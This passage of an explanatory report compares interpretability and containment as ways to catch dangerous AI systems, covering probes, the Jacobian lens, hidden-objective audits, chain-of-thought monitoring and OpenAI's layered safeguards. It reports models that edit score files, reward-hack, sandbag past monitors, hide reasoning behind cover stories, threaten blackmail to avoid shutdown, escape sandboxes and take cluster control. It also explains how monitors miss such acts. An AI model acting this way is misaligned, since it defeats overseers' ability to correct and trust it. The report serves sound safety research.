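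These graphs simplify the network, so researchers check them by changing a feature and seeing whether the output changes as predicted. They replace the network's activations $h$ with $h + \alpha d$, where $d$ is the feature's pattern and $\alpha$ is positive to strengthen it or negative to weaken it. If the output doesn't change, the feature may accompany the behaviour without causing it.

OpenAI applied this approach to GPT-4o after training the model to give wrong answers in one narrow area had made it behave unethically in many others. Using a sparse autoencoder, the researchers found "misaligned persona" features that became more active after the bad training. Changing the most important one altered how often the model misbehaved. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples restored good behaviour. Developers can therefore use the feature as an early warning of a problem that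 a small amount of extra training may fix.

### Putting internal states into words

Several newer methods turn activations directly into words. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that a model's current internal state makes it more likely to say, now or later.

The researchers calculate how a tiny change in the activations at one layer would change the model's final-layer state, both at the same token and at later ones. They average this over a thousand prompts to get one matrix for each layer:

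$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right], \qquad t' \ge t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the list of activations at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. To read a new internal state, the researchers multiply it by $J_\ell$ and then apply the calculation the model normally uses to choose its next token. This ranks all the words in the model's vocabulary. Averaging over many prompts identifies what an internal state generally disposes the model to say, not just its effect in one context.

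In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" was high on the list just before the model answered "soccer". When they swapped the pattern for "soccer" with the one for "rugby", the model said it had thought of rugby. They repeated the swap in 14 categories, such as countries and animals, and the new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

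They then tested whether any other representation of the same concept would work as well as these word patterns. They split each concept's representation into a part made from a few word patterns and a remainder. The word-pattern part accounted for only 6–7% of the representation's variance, but swapping it worked in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at equal strength. When they also kept the concept from re-entering the word patterns at later layers, the remainder's success rate fell to zero.

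The word patterns affect reasoning as well as reports. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes asking a model how many legs "the animal that spins webs" has. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the lens detects it partway through the model's processing. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, a single swap from "France" to "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

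However, much of what a model does seems not to depend on these patterns. When the researchers removed the most active ones throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model named the wrong language but kept writing in Spanish. The lens might therefore miss harmful behaviour that a model has learned so thoroughly that it no longer requires this kind of reasoning. The lens also covers only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in a single token, although the researchers have begun to extend it to phrases.

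Two tests bear directly on safety. In the first, the researchers examined a model that their colleagues had trained to write subtly sabotaged code. Even when the model answered ordinary requests with code that looked normal, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of its response. In the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. It never did, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. After the researchers turned off the patterns related to being tested, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. This suggests that its good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test, although turning off the patterns may also have affected its reasoning in other ways.

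*Natural language autoencoders* produce whole descriptions instead of single words. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) explains that they consist of two language models, both copied from the model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. For example, the description might be "a question about a spider, with a number expected next". Training rewards the pair for making the rebuilt activation close to the original:

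$$\text{minimise } \lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2,$$

where $V$ writes the description and $R$ rebuilds the activation from it. These descriptions are easier to read than a list of features, but some contain false details about the text the model was reading, and more training does not make this less frequent.

An *activation oracle* is a model that answers questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes how researchers insert the activations into the oracle's prompt in place of some tokens and ask about them in plain English. Researchers train the oracle on questions with known answers, such as what text came before the activation. An overseer can then ask about anything, but a fluent answer to a question unlike those in its training may be wrong.

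### Searching for a planted objective

To test whether such tools can find a dangerous aim, researchers need a model whose aim they know. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere described such an experiment in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it learned that these programs gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, so it added chocolate where it did not belong. They then asked four teams, who did not know about this aim, to find out what was wrong with the model.

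Three teams with access to the model's weights and training data identified its hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and ordinary questioning. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and read its replies, and failed to find the objective.

The result shows that deep access helps an auditor, but not how much of the benefit came from interpretability. The fourth team lacked both the weights and the training data, and critics have argued that the sparse autoencoders mainly helped the other teams search that data for incriminating passages. A later audit using natural language autoencoders succeeded without training data, which partly answers this criticism.

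*AuditBench* (2026) compares auditing tools more systematically. It has 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. An AI investigator tries to find each model's behaviour with whatever tools the researchers provide. The investigator did best with tools that help it prompt the model and study the replies, and these tools don't need access to the model's internals.

An investigator may fail to make good use of what an interpretability tool shows. *How to train your model organism* (2026) discusses this gap and gives auditing agents the task of finding biases planted in medical models. Auditing by prompts alone worked much better on models that readily stated their planted bias (correlation 0.79). Prompting may therefore look better in these tests than it would against a model that concealed its aim well.

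### How developers use these methods

When developers release or announce a model, they publish a *system card*, a report on the model's abilities and safety tests. Interpretability is now a regular part of Anthropic's system cards, and the card for Mythos Preview has a section on the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability* lists some of the sparse autoencoder features that Anthropic used for this work, with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

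In the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. Anthropic's researchers found "manipulation" among the words the lens showed as the model typed the false values. The edit was already visible in the model's actions, but the lens provided evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake.

In the Mythos 5 system card, Anthropic reports that interpretability indicates the model represents its occasional reckless or destructive actions as transgressive while it carries them out. The card also examines coding tasks where the model might try to fool an automatic grader. Digital Applied (2026) reports that in about 24% of those training episodes, the model's internal activity showed awareness of being graded, but the model almost never put this into writing, so someone reading its chain of thought would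 have missed nearly all of these cases.

Examples of such evidence changing a release decision are harder to find. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.7's internal representation of being tested, the model's deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in any earlier generation. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning and released the model anyway. The finding was still valuable because it changed how much readers should trust the model's ordinary test results.

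OpenAI uses interpretability mainly to decide which activity deserves closer inspection. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a monitoring system whose first layer is activation probes. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*, OpenAI sets the probes to catch as many problems as possible, even if this causes false alarms. Flagged activity goes to an AI reviewer that reads the agent's conversation, reasoning and tool use.

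OpenAI is still testing whether the probes can catch unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity they don't flag. The training of frontier models and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer, so OpenAI relies on reading text for some of its most sensitive work. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists fixed tests, observation of models during training and use, and AI agents that try to provoke bad behaviour as its three main approaches, but not interpretability.

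That may change. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. One of them, Goodfire, will place interpretability researchers inside OpenAI to analyse model internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) describes probes that detect when a model is earning reward by cheating, so Goodfire already has a tool for one of the problems behind the July attack.

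Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted its focus from fully understanding how neural networks work toward research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*. One reason is concern that models will write down less of their reasoning. Another is the demand for investigations after incidents, which often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. Anthropic has already used interpretability to investigate its models' break-ins during cyber tests.

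## Whether inspection can be relied on to catch a dangerous system

A developer who trusts a model because inspectors looked inside it and found nothing wrong is relying on four conditions. A dangerous aim must show up in the model's activity in a form people can read, and the inspectors' tools must find it. The reading must stay accurate as models become more capable and as training changes them. Someone must then act on it in time. If each condition had an independent 90% chance of holding, the chance that all four held would be $0.9^4$, or about 66%.

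### Amodei's bet and Nanda's doubts

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that people need to understand AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful. He wrote that watching a model's behaviour to find out whether it is deceitful is a bit like asking someone whether they are a terrorist. He wanted a check-up closer to an MRI scan, with a high probability of finding many kinds of problem, including tendencies to lie or seek power.

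Recent progress made Amodei optimistic. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, and had begun to trace how features combine into steps of reasoning. Auditors had also found a flaw planted in a model, partly with the help of interpretability tools. Amodei said he would bet strongly on a reliable "MRI for AI" within 5 to 10 years. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

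He also thought AI systems equal to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive before then, in 2026 or 2027. He therefore supported export controls on chips, partly because democracies could use some of a one- or two-year lead to get interpretability ready. He did not want governments to mandate the scans yet, because it wasn't clear what a law should require.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Nanda (2025) explains why he changed his mind in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He accepts that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but thinks people who focus on them overlook equally serious flaws in interpretability. Interpretability tools make errors, and researchers can't check the results against an independent record of what a model is computing.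 Models also seem to contain a long tail of messy rules of thumb alongside their tidier mechanisms. Nanda guesses that deception is one of the tidier mechanisms, but he isn't sure.

His most important argument is that evidence of deception is much easier to find than proof of its absence. Nobody knows whether inspectors would need to understand 90% of a model or 99.99% of it before they could rule deception out. He tentatively defines high reliability as something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that any current line of research will achieve that against a superintelligence. He still supports funding interpretability, because even an unreliable method helps if its errors differ from those of other methods.

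Amodei and Nanda disagree less than this suggests. Amodei did not claim that the tools of 2025 were good enough, and Nanda later added a note that Amodei had not called interpretability the only reliable path. They differ mainly over how far the tools can improve. Nanda hedges even on this, since he can't predict what huge numbers of AI researchers might discover.

Nanda has since moved further towards simple methods. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he called himself a "big convert to probes", and Wiblin reported in his introduction that the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field is "probably dead". In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described his team's move from trying to understand models completely to work that it could test on existing ones. Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change in 2026.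 Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that Amodei published an essay that September about pacing frontier development, which fits his earlier worry that AI would advance faster than interpretability tools.

### What there is to find

The probes described earlier are good evidence that misbehaviour such as lying about a hidden goal or *reward hacking* (earning reward by cheating) leaves readable traces inside a model. The evidence on reward hacking comes from Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools. But in nearly all these experiments, the model was misbehaving when it was probed, and the researchers knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for.

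A dangerous aim may not look sinister. One reader of Nanda's essay pointed out that a system might decide to restrict people's freedom for their own good, and a search for hostile thoughts would then find nothing. The agents that attacked Hugging Face seem to have been trying to learn how a scoring program worked, so a probe for malice might have missed them even though a probe for cheating might have flagged them. Inspectors therefore have to guess the right kind of danger in advance, unless they use a tool that looks for anything unusual.

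Another reader asked Nanda about a deception detector from Apollo Research that was reportedly 95–99% accurate. He replied that he would be "shocked" if probes gave more than 99% confidence in unfamiliar situations on new generations of models. Later experiments mostly support him, since the detectors that did well were detecting lies that researchers had instructed or trained the models to tell.

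### Why a clean result is weak evidence

Suppose that inspectors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. Their tools find such an aim in 60% of the models that have one, and wrongly report one in 5% of the models that don't. If the tools report an aim, the probability that it exists rises to about 57%. If they report nothing, it falls to

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.40}{0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.95} \approx 4.5\%.$$

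A clean result has roughly halved the probability that the system is dangerous, which is useful but far from proof of safety. If the tools find only 20% of dangerous aims, the probability falls only to about 8.6%. Inspectors usually can't tell which case they are in, because they don't know how much their tools miss.

Inspection methods probably miss a lot. Amodei estimated that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, so the 30 million features that Anthropic had found would be at most about 3% of them. In the discussion under Nanda's essay, one researcher estimated that the best explanations so far account for 20–50% of the tiny parts of a model they were meant to explain.

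To get around this problem, another participant suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out anything dangerous that might be in the rest. Inspection would then also serve as a kind of containment. The objection was that researchers can think they understand a feature when its label is slightly wrong, or when its exact values carry information that the label leaves out. The idea may be worth pursuing, but nobody is close to understanding 99.9% of a model.

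The miss rate is also hard to measure because there are few known examples of models that became deceptive on their own. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* announced that the company would publish real cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour, starting with six. If a detector misses a fraction $m$ of such cases, and the cases are independent, it catches all six with probability $(1-m)^6$. Even a detector that misses 39% would catch all six about 5% of the time, so catching them all would be weak evidence that its miss rate is low. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses less than 1%, researchers would need about 300 real cases without a miss. For 0.1%, which is roughly Nanda's standard, they would need about 3,000.

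Researchers can create as many artificial cases of deception as they like, but these may be easier to spot than real ones. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study in which AI auditors read other agents' logs and caught 71–81% of the cases of *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. All of those cases were synthetic. The shortage of evidence also limits what developers can promise. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says structured safety documentation should be required before frontier training continues, but acknowledges that making it as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is hard because each new level of AI capability brings new complexity.

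A clean result is even weaker evidence when the model can recognise tests. According to the news site Forkast, when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (released in September 2026) used a lot of reasoning, Apollo Research found signs of test awareness in 41.1% of its samples. The true share may be higher if the model sometimes recognised a test without writing this down, as Mythos 5 did during training. A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave worse outside it, but testers can no longer assume that it will behave the same way. OpenAI now discusses test awareness as a problem for its own fixed tests.

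Interpretability can help catch a dangerous system even if it can't certify a model as safe. In 2025 Nanda recommended using it to suppress a model's awareness of being tested, as Anthropic later did with Claude Opus 4.7. This produced a warning that ordinary tests alone would have missed. Nanda's later talk drew on similar work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which a simple method worked better than more complicated ones. But researchers can suppress only the signs of awareness they have found.

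### Monitoring the chain of thought

Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler than reading its activations, and in 2025 Nanda considered it the more promising place to start. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it produces each piece of text, so it probably has to write down intermediate steps for tasks near the limit of its ability. A plan of that difficulty is therefore likely to appear in the text.

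In mid-2025, Tomek Korbak and his co-authors, including several OpenAI researchers, warned that this advantage might not last. They called chain-of-thought monitoring a valuable but "fragile" way to oversee AI agents, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

Training can make inspection less reliable. If a developer rewards a model for reasoning that looks acceptable, the model may learn to write acceptable reasoning without behaving any better. The same could happen with probes if developers trained models against them. Anthropic says this is why it doesn't train its models against the monitor that searches its training data for reward hacking. Companies put great effort into making a model's replies sound friendly, so its activations may reveal more than its text, at least until developers train on those too.

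Chain-of-thought monitoring could also become impossible if developers scale up designs that carry reasoning forward as internal numbers instead of text. Forkast reports this warning from Buck Shlegeris, who heads Redwood Research. If that happened, interpretability would matter much more, because overseers would have little else to inspect.

Earlier in 2026, around the launch of GPT-5.4, OpenAI reported reassuring evidence that reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought. But on 3 September, its *Safety overview* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. In tests that pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes got certain kinds of sabotage past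 them.

OpenAI gave several reasons not to overstate these findings. Most come from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI saw no sign of reasoning concealed in a secret code within ordinary text, and the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning that complex tasks require. The model also behaved better overall than GPT-5.6 Sol, receiving about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

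The last figure may be misleading. If the system that raised the flags relied partly on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less in its reasoning would receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better. More encouragingly, Forkast reports that monitors that see only the model's actions did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. But those monitors can't help much with sandbagging, because a deliberately wrong answer can look like an honest mistake.

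OpenAI called the trend serious and concluded that it needs ways to audit models beyond reading their chains of thought. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes a debate over whether the company's own training choices had made Astra harder to monitor. Korbak was among the researchers who voiced concern publicly.

In November, Mills published a more alarming account, based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to these sources, the most advanced unreleased models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the monitors. Mills doesn't name the sources, give any measurements or say whether the models did this unprompted or only when testers pushed them to. The claim is similar to what OpenAI reported about Astra but goes well beyond it.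 Neither company confirmed it in the replies that Mills quotes. OpenAI said that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

If the account is right, reading a chain of thought could be worse than having none, because a reviewer may believe a convincing cover story and dismiss a true alarm. The obvious check would be to compare the text with the model's activations or with independent records of its actions.

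### Rare dangers and false alarms

Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if dangerous actions are rare. Suppose that one action in 100,000 is dangerous, and that a monitor catches 99% of dangerous actions but also flags 1% of harmless ones. Out of 10 million actions, 100 are dangerous and the monitor catches 99 of them. It also flags

$$0.01 \times 9{,}999{,}900 = 99{,}999$$

harmless actions. That is about 1,000 false alarms for each real one, so an alarm is real only about 0.1% of the time. At 30 seconds each, a person would need more than 800 hours to read them all, and might well stop paying attention long before the end.

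However, a second, more expensive check can filter the alarms before anyone reads them. Suppose it confirms 95% of the real alarms and 0.1% of the false ones. That would leave about 94 real alarms and 100 false ones, which a person could read in under two hours. Because the second check examines only about 1% of all actions, it would only double the total cost even if it cost 100 times as much per action as the first.

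OpenAI built its monitoring system on this principle. After the probes and the AI reviewer described earlier, an investigating agent reads the whole history of a suspicious case and can run code to test its conclusions. For sensitive work, another automated stage compares the transcript with network records and then decides whether to alert a person.

The arithmetic assumes the two checks make different mistakes. If both depend on the same misleading chain of thought, the second will tend to repeat the first's mistakes. Network records don't depend on what the model wrote. A second check also can't recover anything the first missed. In the example, the two checks together catch 94% of dangerous actions, fewer than the first alone.

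OpenAI's random 5% sample of unflagged activity is meant to catch cases the probes miss. If an agent took 60 harmful actions that the probes couldn't see, the sample would have a 95% chance of including at least one, but it would have only a 5% chance of including a single decisive action. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed some of its traffic at a much lower rate, 0.2%, including the cyber tests in which its models broke into real companies. If each of the six runs had a 0.2% chance of review, a reviewer had about a 1.2% chance of seeing at least one.

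False-alarm figures from experiments can look far better than they would in practice. The AI auditors that OpenTools describes caught about 98% of reward hacking and raised 1.5 false alarms for each real catch, which human reviewers might be able to handle. But if cheating were 1,000 times rarer relative to honest work, the same auditors would raise about 1,500 false alarms for each real catch.

### Acting in time

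The escape of 20 September is the best evidence that a warning can work. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI's monitors flagged the model's route to the internet within 15 minutes, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. So the team could investigate while the training run was still going. OpenAI's claim that its new system would have caught the July attack is weaker evidence. It rests on a replay in which the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, and nobody outside the company has validated it.

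OpenAI's monitoring was still uneven in late October. Diario TI reports that alerts outside frontier training reached people only during working hours, and that alerts for internal use of Codex were switched off. An alert on a Friday evening could wait until Monday, far longer than the July agents needed to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research also found that about 10% of the Codex traffic that should have been monitored between May and July may have gone unreviewed. OpenAI says it has fixed most of the faults they identified.

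Anthropic's system mainly reviews internal activity after the fact, using weaker models than the ones it watches, so it may find a problem too late to prevent harm. METR examined Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because of the models' limited abilities rather than the safeguards. That reason will become less convincing as the models improve.

Investigations after an incident also have trouble keeping up. The Hugging Face investigators had about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files from the agents' message board. Hall and Thompson (2026) report in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* that they spent roughly $400,000 on having AI models analyse this material and were unsure how far they could trust the results. People can check a sample of the analysis by hand, but the sample may miss the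 few messages that matter.

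## Containment and interpretability compared

A developer with limited staff, or a government drafting a rule, may have to decide whether to improve containment or interpretability first. The table compares the two approaches.

| | Containment | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| What it assumes | Builders know the routes out and roughly what the system can do | Dangerous aims leave readable traces, and the tools find them |
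| What it prevents | Actions through closed channels, whatever the system's aims | Nothing directly, because someone has to act on the findings |
| How it fails | Missing barriers, wrong settings, unforeseen routes, persuaded staff | Missed aims, false alarms, readings that training has made unreliable |
| Is failure visible? | Often, if someone monitors the boundary | Rarely, until the system acts |
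| As capability grows | Weakens as systems find more routes | Uncertain, since both the tools and the models are changing |
| Can outsiders verify it? | Yes for chips, cables and power, but software settings require access | Only with access to the weights |
| Cost | Slower research and a less useful system | Modest computing costs for probes, but years of research |
| Copied weights | Out of reach once they run elsewhere | Anyone with a copy can study it, but this does not restrain other copies |

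### Where they differ most

A broken container usually leaves evidence outside the model. When a model got online during OpenAI's September training run, monitors flagged it within 15 minutes. But if a probe misses a hidden aim, its result looks the same as the result for a harmless model, possibly until the model acts. A container's failure also goes unnoticed if nobody is watching the boundary, as Anthropic's break-ins did for up to three months.

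Outsiders can count chips and trace cables without knowing anything about the model. This helps less when the barrier is software. The escapes from OpenAI in 2026 involved a shared package service and a wrong setting in the domain name system, and an inspector looking at cables would have found neither. To check software barriers or repeat an interpretability result, outsiders need the developer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

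OpenAI's agreements with four outside assessors provide unusually deep access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that, depending on their task, assessors can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training). Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But OpenAI keeps some control over what the public learns. It may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, though not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

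August (2026), in *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI*, describes the same dependence on goodwill from an auditor's point of view. A university hired her to review a chatbot meant for general questions, and she discovered that it had opened students' personal records. The university's engineers had fixed the fault but kept no official record of it. August proposes a legal deadline for reporting incidents, along with independent audits of both test environments and released products. Such audits would be especially useful for containment, because nearly all the known escapes began in tests or training.

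Neither approach can restrain a thief who has copied the weights. An overseer with the same weights could learn what the stolen model is likely to do, but could not make the thief run a probe on it. A model's abilities can also spread without anyone copying its weights, through *distillation*, in which one model learns from another's outputs. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that a second model could pick up a frontier model's hacking skills this way but not its safeguards. Probes trained on the original might not work on the second model, because its internal numbers would be different.

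The original model's hidden reasoning is especially valuable for distillation, so OpenAI has made it harder to extract. In an internal test, automated attacks succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. But a rival can still train on the model's answers, which customers need to see.

### Putting containment first

The main attraction of containment is that it works on systems nobody understands. Outsiders can verify some of the limits, and even an imperfect barrier gives people time to study the system or agree on rules.

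The best reply is that containment needs more understanding of the system than this suggests. Builders have to match the container to the system's abilities, but they learn about those abilities from tests that a capable system may recognise or deliberately fail. If they underestimate the system, they will build too weak a container, as OpenAI did when it rebuilt its package service in July.

Containers also need monitoring, as Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit research organisation. She observes that laboratories quickly locked down their systems after the summer's incidents, but argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities. In her view, people can't contain or control what they can't see. This is too strong if taken literally,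 since an air gap can contain a program that nobody is watching. Her claim is much more convincing for the containers that developers mostly use, which depend on complicated software and frequently changing settings.

The value of extra time depends on how people use it. A developer that spends a year of successful containment making its models more capable, but learns little about their aims, will end the year with a harder problem. The argument for containment is strongest for a new model, because developers know least about it then and can still limit its access without disrupting anyone who relies on it.

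### Putting interpretability first

Containment alone never shows that a system is safe to release. If a model completes 1,000 independent runs in a container without misbehaving, its developers can be 95% confident that it misbehaves in fewer than about 0.3% of runs under those conditions. But the model may be behaving well because it recognises the container. To be useful to a hospital or a bank, it will eventually need access to real records and accounts. People who prioritise interpretability argue that only understanding the model's aims can justify that access.

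Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* describes what full success in interpretability might bring. Developers could weaken the parts of a model responsible for cheating and deception, explain strange behaviour without guessing, and monitor models in use with something close to a perfect brain scan. The essay says the field is still very far from this goal. It discusses Cammarata's recent work on neurons, but warns that he could be wrong about the result or what it means.

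The strongest objection to this argument is that inspection may also become less effective as models become more capable. Models increasingly recognise tests, and GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. A clean result from today's tools is weak evidence of safety, so a developer that treated it as proof might release a dangerous system, while waiting for proof might delay release indefinitely.

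Developers also have options between a sealed container and full release. They can open one channel at a time, watch what happens and close it again if necessary. Behavioural tests can also give them grounds to hold a model back. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi describes how OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In tests, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. These methods can miss a model that behaves well only while it is being watched, and a reliable reading of the model's aims would add most in that case.

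OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, argue that people could still lose control of a fully aligned system if its abilities went far beyond what they can understand. If Altman and Brockman are right, some limits on what a system can do would still be needed even if inspectors could reliably read its aims.

### What adding safeguards achieves

Developers can use containment and interpretability together, but how much this helps depends on whether they fail for the same reasons. Suppose that a test has three layers of protection and that each fails once in 100 runs. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail in the same run is

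$$0.01^3 = 10^{-6},$$

or one in a million. Over 141,000 runs, about as many as Anthropic reviewed, the chance of at least one complete failure is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{141{,}000} \approx 13\%.$$

That is far too high if a complete failure could be catastrophic. A fourth independent layer of the same quality would reduce it to about 0.14%.

If a single fault defeats every layer at once and occurs once in 1,000 runs, the developer should expect about 141 complete failures over the same number of runs, with practically no chance of avoiding them all. A fourth layer with the same weakness would make no difference. Even if the fault were 100 times rarer, it would still have about a 76% chance of occurring at least once. The developer would therefore gain much more from finding the shared fault than from adding another layer.

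A more capable model can cause a similar problem even without a shared fault. If it is ten times as likely to get past each layer, each layer fails once in 10 runs instead of once in 100, and all three fail together once in 1,000 runs instead of once in a million. Failure rates measured on last year's model could therefore be badly misleading.

### Weaknesses they share

Containment and interpretability have some quite different weaknesses. A network setting can be wrong, and a probe can miss an unfamiliar kind of deception, but neither failure causes the other. On 20 September, OpenAI's barrier failed but its monitoring worked. That is good evidence for both barriers and monitoring, but weaker evidence for interpretability. OpenAI's frontier training runs go straight to a reviewer that reads text and actions, so the probes probably contributed little to the monitoring's success.

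Containment and interpretability usually depend on the same computers. An agent with administrator control of a cluster might be able to open a network connection, switch off the probes and alter the records. In July, agents gained that level of control over one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI has since designed its network controls so that breaking into one job or supporting service is not enough to reach the internet. A hand-operated breaker is safer still in this respect, because an agent that controls the cluster cannot use that control to disable it. Physical controls are cruder than software, but they probably share fewer weaknesses with interpretability.

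The two approaches also depend on the same people. If on-call staff decide an alert isn't serious, it matters little whether it came from a probe or a firewall. A job that nobody has registered may have neither a strong sandbox nor a monitor. A manager with a deadline may weaken both safeguards to speed up the work.

The growing use of AI in safety work could add another shared weakness. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. Its models already attack its sandboxes to find holes, and they also review activity for signs of misbehaviour. If models with similar training have the same blind spot, they may miss a hole in the sandbox and also fail to notice when another model uses it. Having people or another developer's models repeat some of the work would reduce this risk, provided those models don't share the blind spot.

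### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI has described how it combines its safeguards in more detail than most developers have. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) names four layers: the model's alignment, sandboxing, safeguards that block harmful activity, and monitoring. OpenAI changes how much it relies on each layer as a model moves from training to release.

During training, when alignment is least certain, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. Each job runs inside sandboxes and virtual machines, and a network perimeter cuts the whole cluster off from the internet. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that if a model still gets online, the system alerts security staff and automatically pauses the work.

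At OpenAI, a model that passes a safety review can go to employees, who may connect it to the internet, the company's chat service and its code. OpenAI depends more on alignment at this stage, along with real-time monitoring and controls against leaks. Before public release, the company runs more tests and studies the alerts from internal use. Outside parties also test its most capable models.

This order is sensible because containment is most useful when developers know least about the model. But it also makes alignment matter most when the model reaches the most people, and OpenAI's evidence of alignment still comes largely from behaviour. Before employees use a model, for example, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors can detect unsafe actions. A model that behaves well in tests for the wrong reasons could therefore gain more access at each stage.

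### Safety cases

OpenAI wants developers to justify these decisions in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) treats safety cases as arguments about deployment, but OpenAI's September guidelines apply them earlier, to the reinforcement learning stage, in which rewards shape a model's behaviour. The guidelines don't cover internal use or public release (The Indian Express, *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*).

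The guidelines combine alignment training, containment and monitoring. Developers should penalise attempts to exploit the training environment and set limits on how often a model can recognise tests before training has to stop. The automatic graders shouldn't see the model's chain of thought, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its reasoning. For containment, developers should use versions of the model in training to attack the sandbox and every service the model can reach. They should also store agents' records where nobody can edit them afterwards.

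IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes rules for the people who oversee training runs. Several senior managers, such as the head of safety and the chief scientist, should each be able to veto a training run. The managers in charge of the run should be accountable for its safety case, including in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

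The automatic pause would remove one shared weakness, because an unanswered alert would stop the run. It wouldn't help if staff answered an alert and wrongly dismissed it, as happened in June. Several vetoes offer some protection against a hurried manager, but much less if all the managers rely on the same faulty test results. thezvi thinks the guidelines might not be enough, but would be a very large improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out.

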